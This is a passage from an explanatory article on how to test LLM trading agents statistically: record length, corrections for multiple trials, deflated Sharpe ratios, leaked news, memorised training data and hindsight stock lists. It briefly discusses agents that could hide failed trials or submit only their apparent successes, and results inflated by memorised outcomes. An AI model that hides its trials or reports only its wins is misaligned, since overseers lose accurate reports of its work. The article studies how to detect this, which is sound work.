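FINSABER, a testing framework built by Li and colleagues, provides better evidence. It covers more than 100 stocks from 2004 to 2024. In the main test, Li and colleagues chose stocks at the start of each one-year window from the S&P 500 as it stood then, including companies that later left the stock exchange. The agent then decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold. They repeated this with several ways of choosing the stocks and averaged the results over all stocks and windows.

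| How FINSABER chose the stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 6.7% a year, Sharpe 0.32 | −0.1%, Sharpe −0.25 | 4.5%, Sharpe 0.09 |
| Strongest recent gains | 9.9% a year, Sharpe 0.38 | 3.6%, Sharpe 0.03 | 14.0%, Sharpe 0.10 |

On the random stocks, both agents did worse than buying and holding. On the recent winners, FinAgent had the higher average return but the lower average Sharpe ratio, so whether it did better depends on the measure. This can happen when a few very large gains lift the average return but most results are mediocre. After adjusting for market exposure, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of skill in either agent.

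The language models' training data may have included some of this history, which should have helped them, so their poor results are even stronger evidence against them. However, the tests cover only two agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and don't show how an agent built on a current model would do.

### How long a record must be

Suppose an agent's return above the risk-free rate averages m per period over n periods, with a standard deviation of s. The t-statistic is the number of standard errors by which that average exceeds zero:

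$$t = \frac{m}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{m}{s}\sqrt{n}$$

If a year has k periods, the annual Sharpe ratio is SR = (m/s)√k and the record covers T = n/k years. Substituting these gives

$$t \approx SR\,\sqrt{T} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad T \approx \left(\frac{t}{SR}\right)^2$$

A common standard is a t-statistic of at least 2, which an agent whose true average excess return is zero reaches about 2% of the time. Buying and holding large US stocks earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 in the later part of Gencay's experiment, and a track record with that ratio takes (2/0.6)² years, or about 11, to meet the standard.

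| Length of record | Annual Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks (Alpha Arena Season 1.5) | 10.2 |
| 17 days (Alpha Arena Season 1) | 9.3 |
| 6 weeks (HKU) | 5.9 |
| 3 months | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 1.2 |
| 11 years | 0.6 |

The formula no longer contains k, the number of periods per year. An agent that makes a decision every three minutes produces thousands of data points in 17 days, but they don't make the estimate of its average return any more precise. The total gain depends only on the account's starting and ending values, and measuring the account more often in between gives a better estimate of how much it fluctuates. Frequent trading helps only if it gives the agent more independent chances to use its skill and so raises its Sharpe ratio. That may be why Li and colleagues recommend at least three years of data for daily strategies and 10 to 20 years for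 weekly or monthly ones.

These lengths are minimums. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has only about an even chance of reaching t = 2 after 11 years, because its measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance it needs about 22 years. The formula also assumes that returns are independent and have constant volatility, which describes a leveraged crypto account poorly. It applies to one agent chosen in advance, so an agent picked as the best of many needs a higher t-statistic.

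A long enough record can still come from the wrong period. Nguyen and Pham report that TradingAgents had Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 in its three-month test, which correspond to t-statistics of about 2.8 to 4.1 and are easily statistically significant. But the test covered one short stretch of a rising market, and the t-statistic only measures how large the gains were compared with their fluctuations, not whether the agent would do as well in other conditions.

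No language model stays in use for 11 years, so developers can't wait that long. They can instead test a narrower skill that produces many separate results. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks ten models to predict the direction of company earnings estimates, and ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. If that came from 100 independent predictions, it would be 3.6 standard errors better than a coin toss. But it was the best result so far on this test, and a coin toss is the wrong comparison if most estimates move in the same direction. Correct earnings predictions also don't necessarily make money.

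Another option is to measure the agent's lead over a benchmark rather than its total return. Suppose an agent earns 12% a year above the risk-free rate and the benchmark earns 6% above it. The agent's returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.6. If the agent and the benchmark rise and fall together, the gap between them might have a standard deviation of only 6 points, and the agent's average lead of 6 points would reach t = 2 in four years.

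### Testing the dates and the benchmark

The simplest way to check a start date is to calculate the results from every other possible start date. An agent with five years of monthly returns has 49 twelve-month periods, and its owner can report the median result, the worst, and the share of periods in which it beat the benchmark. The reader should know if the advertised year is the best of the 49. These periods overlap heavily, so together they contain only about as much information as five separate years.

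Testers should make each period an unbroken run of days. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes agents that ranked futures contracts by expected performance. In 26 of 28 runs, scores on randomly chosen days were more than 0.2 higher than scores on a private test, on a rank-correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. The gaps were smaller when the test days came after the training days. This is probably because neighboring days are similar, so training on Monday and Wednesday gives an agent information about Tuesday.

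The periods should also include different kinds of market. Li and colleagues counted a year as a bull market if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and as a bear market if it lost at least 20%. Buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull years and −0.28 in bear years. FinAgent's ratios were 0.12 and −0.38, and FinMem's were −0.19 and −0.97, so both agents trailed in both kinds of year. Even two decades provide little evidence about crashes. By this definition, 2008 seems to be the only bear year in the sample, because the index fell slightly less than 20% in 2022.

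Choosing the end date after seeing the results can double an unskilled agent's chance of showing a large gain. For example, an unskilled agent's account might follow a random walk with a standard deviation of 20 points a year, ignoring compounding. Once the account first reaches a given gain, it is equally likely to finish the year above or below that level, so the chance of reaching it at some point is twice the chance of finishing above it. This agent has a 16% chance of finishing the year up 20 points or more, but a 32% chance of being up that much at some point during the year.

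| How the owner chooses the dates | Average reported gain for an agent with no skill |
|---|---|
| Both dates fixed in advance | 0 points |
| Start fixed, best end date chosen afterward | 16 points |
| Best start and end dates chosen afterward | 25 points |

The averages in the last two rows are √(2/π) and √(π/2) times the standard deviation. An owner can rule out this advantage by publishing the end date before the test begins and reporting the result on that date, even if the agent keeps trading.

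A fair benchmark carries the same risk as the agent. Suppose an agent returned 10% with a standard deviation of 24 points, in a year when an index fund returned 9% with a standard deviation of 16 and cash paid 3%. The agent seems to have won by 1 point. But an investor willing to accept that much risk could have borrowed money at the cash rate to hold one and a half times as much of the index fund, and earned

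$$3\% + \frac{24}{16}\,(9\% - 3\%) = 12\%$$

The agent therefore lost by 2 points. For a more cautious agent with a standard deviation of only 8 points, the same formula gives a mix of index fund and cash that would have returned 6%. If that agent had earned 7%, it would have beaten the mix despite trailing the index.

The owner should also name the benchmark before the test, because an agent usually beats some alternative. Li and colleagues compared their agents with 13 other strategies. FinMem lost money on the randomly chosen stocks but still had a better Sharpe ratio than three of the 13.

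## Count the trials and correct the result for them

Even when a trading agent beats a fair benchmark over dates fixed in advance, the result may be luck, because its developer may have tried fifty versions and reported the best one. Statisticians have several corrections for this, and all of them require a record of what the developer tried.

### What counts as a trial

The number of trials depends on what the developer was free to choose. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four prompts tested with three memory settings, which makes 12 configurations. Running each one five times makes 60 runs. A developer who averages the five runs and keeps the configuration with the highest average has chosen from 12 results, while one who keeps the best single run has chosen from 60.

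The gap between the two methods is wider than those counts suggest. Suppose the 12 configurations are equally good and their results differ only through random variation between runs. The best of 60 single runs will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the true average. Averaging five runs shrinks the variation by a factor of √5, so the best of 12 averages will be only about 0.7 single-run standard deviations too high. Reruns don't remove luck shared by all of a configuration's runs, such as a test period that happened to suit it.

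Every change a developer makes to an agent after seeing its returns counts as a trial, and so does every candidate the developer tried and dropped. Testing the agent on more stocks doesn't add trials if the developer reports all the stocks together. Trials are harder to count when an agent revises one strategy 40 times. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, advise counting only the version on which an automated search settles. That makes sense if the search had to run to its end. If the agent could have stopped at any version and reported it, all 40 should count, although they will be closely related.

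Developers can use the data without running a backtest. A developer who studies a price chart before deciding to test a momentum strategy has already used the data once. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) lists this among the unsolved difficulties, since nobody can say exactly which looks at the data count as tests.

Most developers of trading agents don't correct for the number of trials. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers, picked to cover the main designs rather than at random, and found no such correction in any of them. FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that gave the highest return during the test period. They reported five repeated runs and a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting this way.

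### Correct the p-value

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over two years, or 504 trading days. A worthless strategy would do at least that well about 1.72% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.0172). That would be good evidence from a single planned test, but it is weaker evidence if the strategy was the best of 50.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of trials, up to a maximum of 1. Here it gives 50 × 0.0172, or 0.86. This is an upper limit on the chance that at least one of 50 worthless strategies would do this well, whether or not the trials are independent. If they are independent, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or 0.58. The two results are close when p is very small.

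Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when a developer wants to know which of several strategies work. Holm's method is less strict and still limits the chance of even one false discovery. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of trials M, the next smallest by M − 1, and so on. Any adjusted value lower than the one before it is raised to match.

False-discovery-rate control instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, use a version by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli. This method leaves the largest p-value unchanged and multiplies each of the others by M × c(M) / i, where i is its rank from the smallest and c(M) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. It then works down from the largest p-value, and lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one above it to match that one. The factor c(M) allows for any relationship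 between the trials. Harvey and Liu apply all three corrections to the same six strategies.

| | Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| Strategy 4 | 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| Strategy 5 | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
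| Strategy 6 | 0.060 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Number below 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Harvey and Liu prefer to control the false discovery rate in finance, because an asset manager who runs many strategies can tolerate a few that don't work. In this example, doing so doesn't help someone who will report only the best strategy, because Strategy 1 has a lower adjusted p-value under Bonferroni than under the false discovery rate adjustment.

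Harvey and Liu also convert the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. For a strategy picked from 200 independent trials, a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years falls to 0.32. Investors often halve backtested Sharpe ratios, but Harvey and Liu argue that this reduces weak results too little and strong ones too much. With 50 trials, their adjustment halved one strategy's ratio of 0.43 but cut another's ratio of 0.78, which came from a longer record, by only 8%.

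### Resample the whole search

The econometrician Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, accounts for related trials directly. According to *QuantCortex* (2026), the test needs the full set of candidate strategies, a benchmark, a performance measure, and data that the tester can resample for all the candidates together.

The tester calculates each candidate's average lead over the benchmark and notes the largest. A computer then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one. It uses the same days for every candidate, so strategies that rose and fell together still do. In each history, the computer subtracts each candidate's real average lead from its artificial one, which leaves only luck, and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which this result is at least as large as the largest real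 lead.

The Reality Check treats every candidate as if it might be as good as the benchmark. Adding many poor, volatile strategies to the search can therefore make the test miss a good one. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability divides each candidate's lead over the benchmark by its standard error and largely ignores candidates that are clearly worse than the benchmark. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes Hansen's test as the less conservative of the two.

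### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio compares a measured Sharpe ratio with a threshold, and allows for the length of the record and the shape of the returns:

$$PSR(h) = \Phi\left(\frac{S - h}{\sigma_S}\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma_S^2 = \frac{1 - gS + \tfrac{1}{4}(\kappa - 1)S^2}{T - 1}$$

The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado is the same formula with the threshold set at the level that the best of N worthless trials would reach by luck:

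$$L = D\,\big[\,0.4228\; z(1 - 1/N) + 0.5772\; z(1 - 1/(eN))\,\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Measured Sharpe ratio per observation (for daily returns, the annual ratio divided by √252) |
| h | Threshold, in the same units |
| L | Luck threshold, which takes the place of h in the deflated Sharpe ratio |
| σ_S | Standard error of S |
| T | Number of observations |
| g | Skewness of the returns: 0 if symmetric, negative if large losses are more common than large gains |
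| κ | Kurtosis: 3 for normal returns, higher if extreme returns are more common |
| D | Standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, in the same units as S |
| N | Number of independent trials |
| 0.5772, 0.4228 | The Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 1 minus that constant |
| e | Euler's number, about 2.718 |
| Φ, z | The cumulative normal distribution and its inverse |

The expression in square brackets approximates the average value of the best of N draws. For N = 50 it gives 2.28, and the exact value is 2.25.

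For the strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, the daily ratio is 1.5/√252, or 0.0945. With normal returns and a threshold of zero,

$$PSR(0) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.0945\sqrt{503}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{2}(0.0945)^2}}\right) = \Phi(2.11) \approx 0.98$$

Suppose the annual Sharpe ratios of the 50 trials have a standard deviation of 0.7. The annual luck threshold is then 0.7 × 2.28, or 1.59, which is 0.1004 per day, and

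$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(0.0945 - 0.1004)\sqrt{503}}{1.002}\right) = \Phi(-0.13) \approx 0.45$$

The best of 50 worthless strategies would usually look slightly better than this one. Luck alone would also produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 over two years (1/√2), so the spread is not evidence that the 50 trials differed in skill. To reach the usual standard of 0.95, the best of the 50 would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 2.77, compared with 1.17 for a single strategy specified in advance.

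The 0.98 and the 0.45 measure how unusual the result would be if the true Sharpe ratio were exactly at the threshold, which is zero for the first and the luck threshold for the second. People usually describe them as the probability that the true ratio is above the threshold, but that probability also depends on how common good strategies are. If one search in 20 ends with a good strategy, and the test passes 80% of good strategies and 5% of worthless ones, fewer than half of the strategies that pass are good. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) overlooks this when it concludes that a strategy with a deflated value of 0.90 has a 10% chance of making no money.

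The same post shows that the shape of the returns affects the deflated Sharpe ratio. Its strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 after 100 trials, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The deflated value is 0.90, but it would have been 0.94 if the returns were normally distributed.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting measures the selection process rather than a single strategy. Bailey and colleagues define it as the probability that the strategy with the best results on one part of the data will perform worse than the median candidate on the rest.

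1. Put the returns of all N trials in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the selection set and use the other half as the test set. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on the selection set.
5. Rank that trial among all N on the test set, where 1 is the worst, and divide the rank by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω.
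6. Calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative when the trial is below the median.
7. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 versions of a trading rule on a random walk of 1,000 daily prices. Each version bought or sold on a fixed day each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%, about what picking a strategy at random would give. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

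They also built sets of 100 strategies in which 99 had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full 1,000 days. The probability of overfitting was 70% to 80% when the last strategy had a ratio of 1, and 10% to 20% when it had a ratio of 2. It was close to 100% when all 100 had a ratio of zero, partly because the setup forces each strategy's gains and losses to cancel out over the whole period, so a strategy that does well in one half must do badly in the other.

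Because the method compares ranks, its result can be a poor guide to whether a strategy makes money. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's lead is luck and the probability of overfitting is high, even though any of them would be a fine choice. If nearly all of them are terrible, a mediocre strategy will keep its high rank and the probability will be low. A developer can therefore lower the probability by adding strategies that are bound to fail. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the strategy that minimizes the probability, since that would be another way to overfit.

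### An agent that couldn't hide its trials

Gencay applied both measures to the stock-picking agent described earlier. The agent assembled each strategy from an approved list of signals and portfolio rules and couldn't write its own code. A single backtesting function ran every valid strategy and added it to a trial ledger, so the count of 102 trials doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

After those 102 trials, the luck threshold was 1.21. The best strategy's Sharpe ratio of 1.69 gave a deflated value of 0.86, just below the standard of 0.95. A developer with a lower standard would have accepted the strategy just before its Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18. The probability of overfitting was only 0.01, because most of the other candidates lost money and the best strategy easily kept its rank among them.

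| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design period | Sharpe ratio, later period | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US stocks (2017–2021, then 2022–2025)** | | | |
| Best of GPT-4.1's large search | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's large search | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Best of each of five small GPT-4.1 searches | not listed | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Buy and hold, as a single trial | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
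| Planted strategy with leaked prices | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| **39 exchange-traded funds (2007–2016, then 2017–2025)** | | | |
| Agent's best strategy | 0.37 | −0.23 | not listed |
| Buy and hold, S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | not listed |
| Buy and hold, all 39 funds | 0.33 | 0.71 | not listed |

The five small searches had 18 trials each. All five winning strategies failed the correction, and all five then gained between 26% and 33% over the next four years. Buying and holding the same stocks gained 40.8% with a similar Sharpe ratio, so these gains are weak evidence that the correction wrongly rejected good strategies. Three of the five strategies were also nearly identical, so the five results are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than five.

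Gencay checked whether anything could pass the test, since a test that rejects everything is useless. In the test on exchange-traded funds, a strategy passed if the 95% confidence interval for its later Sharpe ratio lay entirely above zero. Both buy-and-hold portfolios passed, with intervals of 0.24 to 1.53 for the S&P 500 fund and 0.07 to 1.46 for all 39 funds. The agent's strategy lost 21%, and the probability of overfitting had been 0.80, calculated before anyone looked at the later data.

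The passes are better evidence about the later period than about the corrections. A Sharpe ratio of 0.42 over the ten design years gives a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of only about 0.91 with normal returns, so the S&P 500 fund would have missed the 0.95 standard even as a single trial. It passed because the next nine years were very good for US stocks. A portfolio with random weights also made 23% in those years, and its interval of −0.06 to 1.18 barely included zero.

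Specifying a strategy in advance reduces the evidence needed to support it but doesn't improve the strategy. Gencay tested his own trading system the same way, using the weekly rules he had already been following to trade gold, so it counted as one trial and needed almost no correction. It gained 34% in the design period and then lost 13%, while holding gold returned 257%.

The planted strategy used the next day's return, and it passed with a perfect deflated value. It did even better in the later period because the leak continued there. Corrections for the number of trials can't detect such a leak because they assume each backtest was calculated honestly. Gencay suggests treating any two-digit Sharpe ratio as a sign of leaked information.

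His agents used only price and volume signals, and he chose the stocks from a current list, which probably flattered their strategies.

### What later results show about backtests

The largest direct comparison comes from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), by Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues who worked at Quantopian, compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

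Noise in the later results partly explains why that relationship is weak. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even perfect knowledge of them would have explained only a third of the variation in the later results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, although users may also have run more backtests on weak ideas to try to improve them. Wiecki and colleagues made better predictions with a machine-learning model trained on many features of each backtest, which explained 17% of the variation among algorithms held back from training.

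A developer can avoid most of the correction by sealing some data and testing on it once. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, the researchers sealed prices from January to July 2026 until they had frozen their analysis plan. Their own model's forecasts had daily correlations with stock moves of 0.055 and 0.065 in two earlier validation quarters, but 0.020 in the sealed period, which was not statistically significant. They also picked trading conditions that had worked in both validation quarters, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, and these failed in the sealed period too.

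Testing on held-back data also has drawbacks. Harvey and Liu point out that a developer whose strategy fails can revise it and test it again on the same data without outsiders knowing. Holding back half of the data also leaves less for finding good strategies, while holding back a tenth leaves too little to confirm them. They suggest keeping the strategies that pass both a test on held-back data and a multiple-testing correction on all of the data.

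### Where the corrections go wrong

The biggest practical problem is that outsiders rarely have the necessary records.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The best p-value and the number of trials |
| Holm, false discovery rate | The p-value of every trial |
| Reality Check, Hansen's test | The returns of every trial and of the benchmark |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of independent trials, the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and the length, skewness and kurtosis of the best one's returns |
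| Probability of backtest overfitting | The returns of every trial on the same dates |

Xu and colleagues note that the tables of average results in published papers don't contain enough information to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of overfitting. Because its own history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* reports ordinary statistics and states that they apply only to the strategies in the study. Another option is to calculate how many trials would push a result below a given threshold. For the strategy with a two-year Sharpe ratio of 1.5, the deflated Sharpe ratio drops below 0.95 with a second trial and below 0.5 at about 36 trials. A reader can then judge whether the developer is likely to have run fewer trials than that.

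Other people's trials matter too. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 factors that researchers had already tested as explanations of stock returns. An agent that picks a well-known signal on its first attempt benefits from that earlier searching, even though its own ledger will show only one trial.

Counting related trials as if they were independent overcorrects the result. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) describes a search through 2,304 portfolios, which a clustering method reduced to nine independent groups. The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09, the luck threshold was 0.11, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. Treating all 2,304 portfolios as independent, with the same variance, would have raised the threshold to about 0.25 and cut the deflated Sharpe ratio to about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but the choice of clustering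 method could decide whether a stronger strategy passes. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* instead estimates the number of independent trials from how similar their settings are, which can mislead when a small change in a setting produces very different trades.

The spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios can matter even more than the number of trials. The next table shows the deflated value for the same two-year strategy, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, under different assumptions.

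| Independent trials | Standard deviation 0.35 | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Halving the standard deviation from 0.7 to 0.35 raises the strategy's deflated value more than cutting the number of trials from 50 to 10. A developer could therefore raise it by padding the search with near-copies of an average strategy, which shrink the standard deviation. Even an honest developer may not know the true standard deviation. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, estimates it from seven variants because those were the only ones the researchers could rerun. If the seven were independent draws from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate.

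Finally, these corrections reject many good strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, specified in advance, has about a 40% chance of reaching the 0.95 standard after two years. If it has to meet the standard for the best of 50 trials, the chance is below 1%. With 20 years of data, that chance would be about 70%, provided that the trials' Sharpe ratios differ only through luck. So if a strategy with a short record fails the correction, the evidence is too weak to tell whether it is good. An agent's owner can improve the odds of passing more by testing fewer ideas than by searching harder.

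### Pass rates and hypotheses

The same reasoning applies when the outcome isn't a financial return. Gencay suggests that a coding agent's developer should hold back a set of tasks and judge the result on them in light of how many candidate solutions were scored on the visible tests. He hasn't tried this, but the arithmetic is straightforward.

Suppose the standard version of an agent solves 50% of tasks, and a developer tries 20 new configurations on the same 100 tasks. The best one solves 62. A configuration with a true pass rate of 50% would solve 62 or more with probability 0.0105, which is the uncorrected p-value. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the 20 trials to give 0.21, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The developer can then run that one configuration on 100 new tasks. If it solves 62 again, the p-value of 0.0105 needs no correction, because the new run is a single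 trial.

All 20 configurations faced the same tasks, so their scores are correlated, and a Bonferroni correction is probably too strict. A version of White's method can account for this correlation by resampling tasks instead of days, using the same resampled tasks for every configuration.

When a research agent tests many hypotheses, Gencay recommends controlling the false discovery rate over all the ones it scored. Suppose an agent tests 400 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05. If it detects 80% of the true ones, it will report 16 real discoveries and about 19 false ones. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10% would hold the average share of false discoveries to a tenth, but the agent would miss some of the 16 real ones. The calculation has to include all 400 p-values. If the agent submits only its 35 apparent successes, all of them will pass,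 because the largest p-value is already below 0.05.

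## Separate trading skill from leaked information, market exposure and missing costs

A worthless trading record can pass every correction for the number of trials, as Gencay's planted strategy with leaked prices did, because those corrections deal only with luck. A record can also look good because the agent received news too early, its model had memorized the test period, someone chose the stocks with hindsight, the whole market rose, or nobody deducted the costs.

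Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, examined all five with the backtest rta-bench-1. It covers the US stock market during the rising market of January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000 and a list of 56 large companies. After the close of every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators and recent headlines, and its orders are filled at the next morning's open. It can hold up to ten stocks, but it can't borrow or sell short (bet on a falling price).

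### News joined to the wrong price

A backtest has to match each headline to a price that a trader could still get after the headline came out, but many backtests match them by date alone. If a company announces good earnings at 4:05 p.m., the headline has the same date as that day's closing price, which the market set at 4:00. The simulated agent then buys at a price from before the news.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule, which was to buy a stock for one day after a headline said the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and to sell it short after a miss or a cut. The table gives the average return per trade in 2026, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

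| | Joined by calendar date, traded from close to close | Joined by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 (444 trades) | −6.7 (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines from after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

On $10,000 a trade, the rule goes from gaining $32 to losing $6.70. The late headlines account for more than all of the apparent profit. If each late headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first column lost about 16 basis points each.

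Seeing headlines early did not measurably improve agents' returns when their orders were filled at the next open. In 18 pairs of runs, agents that saw the evening's news before deciding earned 1.4 percentage points less than agents that didn't (95% interval for the difference: −4.4 to +1.9). The news was already in the price by the next morning. An auditor should therefore check the time of each simulated purchase as well as the time of each headline.

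Other timing errors vary widely in their effects. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one backtesting rule at a time for six kinds of price-based model (none of them an AI agent) on US and Chinese stocks. A ridge regression on US stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 without these errors. Using averages that included later days' prices added 19.4, and buying at the open based on that same day's high, low and close added 21.7. Three other errors changed the ratio by 0.05 or less: scaling the data with figures from the full sample, estimating links between stocks from future returns, and trading at the same closing price that produced the signal. None of these three added more than 0.5 for any model. That is a lot for a strategy with a true ratio below 1, but most of the effects were close to zero, so finding a leak doesn't prove that it produced the result.

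Wang tests for leaks by picking a day, replacing every later price and headline with a random one, and replaying the agent's recorded orders. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later information has leaked in. To check the method, Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs. When the chosen days were at fixed points in each period, the test missed 12, because the agents decide only every fifth day and a one-day leak shows up only on a decision day. The test caught all 48 when Wang chose decision days instead.

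The test works only if the tester controls everything the agent can read, so it can fail when the agent searches the live web. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes searches limited to pre-2020 documents that still returned material shaped by the 2021 events at the US Capitol. Web pages can also change while keeping their original date.

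### What the model remembers

Correct timestamps don't help if the model learned the outcome in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not statistically significant.

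A tester can check whether an agent uses such memories by running it twice, once normally and once blind. The blind run replaces company names with aliases and dates with day numbers, and starts every stock's price at 100. Across 43 pairs of runs in rta-bench-1, agents that saw the real names earned only 1.3 points more, mainly because they held more stock.

The effect was much larger for one agent in a second study. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had agents trade just before 598 earnings announcements. For announcements before the model's training cutoff, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw the company's name and 1.4 when it didn't. For announcements after the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement when it saw the name.

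Buying every stock before its announcement earned 71.2 basis points in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026, so an agent that remembered nothing could also have done well before the cutoff and badly after it. The blind runs help separate memory from this market change because the blind agent traded the same announcements in the same markets. Before the cutoff, it trailed the version with names by about 30 basis points. For the other three models that traded every announcement, including names never changed the result by more than 7 basis points.

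GPT-5.6 Luna was one of those three, although it clearly remembered something. Given only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates, it predicted the direction of 59.2% of price moves before its cutoff and 53.3% after. A model may therefore remember price moves without using them to trade, so a good score on a memory test doesn't show how much memory inflated the returns.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, cite *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, adds that many of those agents' results became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Memory may not explain the whole drop. Developers usually publish the version that did best on the earlier data, which would cause a drop by itself. Xu and colleagues point out that a later test period also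 brings different market conditions.

Some of the effects that Ren and colleagues report are modest or in the opposite direction. The developers of ChronoBERT, a family of models trained only on text available by a given year, found little bias when predicting the next day's returns from news. Glasserman and Lin removed company names from the headlines they gave GPT-3.5, and its simulated returns improved, apparently because its general knowledge of each company had hurt its predictions more than hindsight had helped them.

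A test should also start several months after the model's stated cutoff. Kong and colleagues cite models that knew of events after their stated cutoff. According to Ren and colleagues, the real cutoffs of six 2026 models were three to six months earlier than stated, so a test from the stated date would be safe for those models.

### Stocks chosen with hindsight

The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are among the largest in the US today, so every agent that trades them in 2020 starts with an advantage. A portfolio with equal amounts of all 56 returned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund. In 2022 the portfolio lost 12.4% and the fund lost 18.6%. The advantage had disappeared by 2026, when the portfolio returned 11.4% and the fund returned 12.1%.

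A list of stocks chosen with hindsight can also make individual trades look skillful. The stocks the agents bought beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days (t = 2.8), but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%.

The simplest test is to compare the agent with an equal holding of every stock on its list instead of with the index. Wang did this for 88 combinations of news type, direction and holding period. Against the S&P 500 fund, 14 combinations had a t-statistic of at least 2 in either direction, but only 4 did against the average of the 56 stocks, which is about as many as luck alone would produce.

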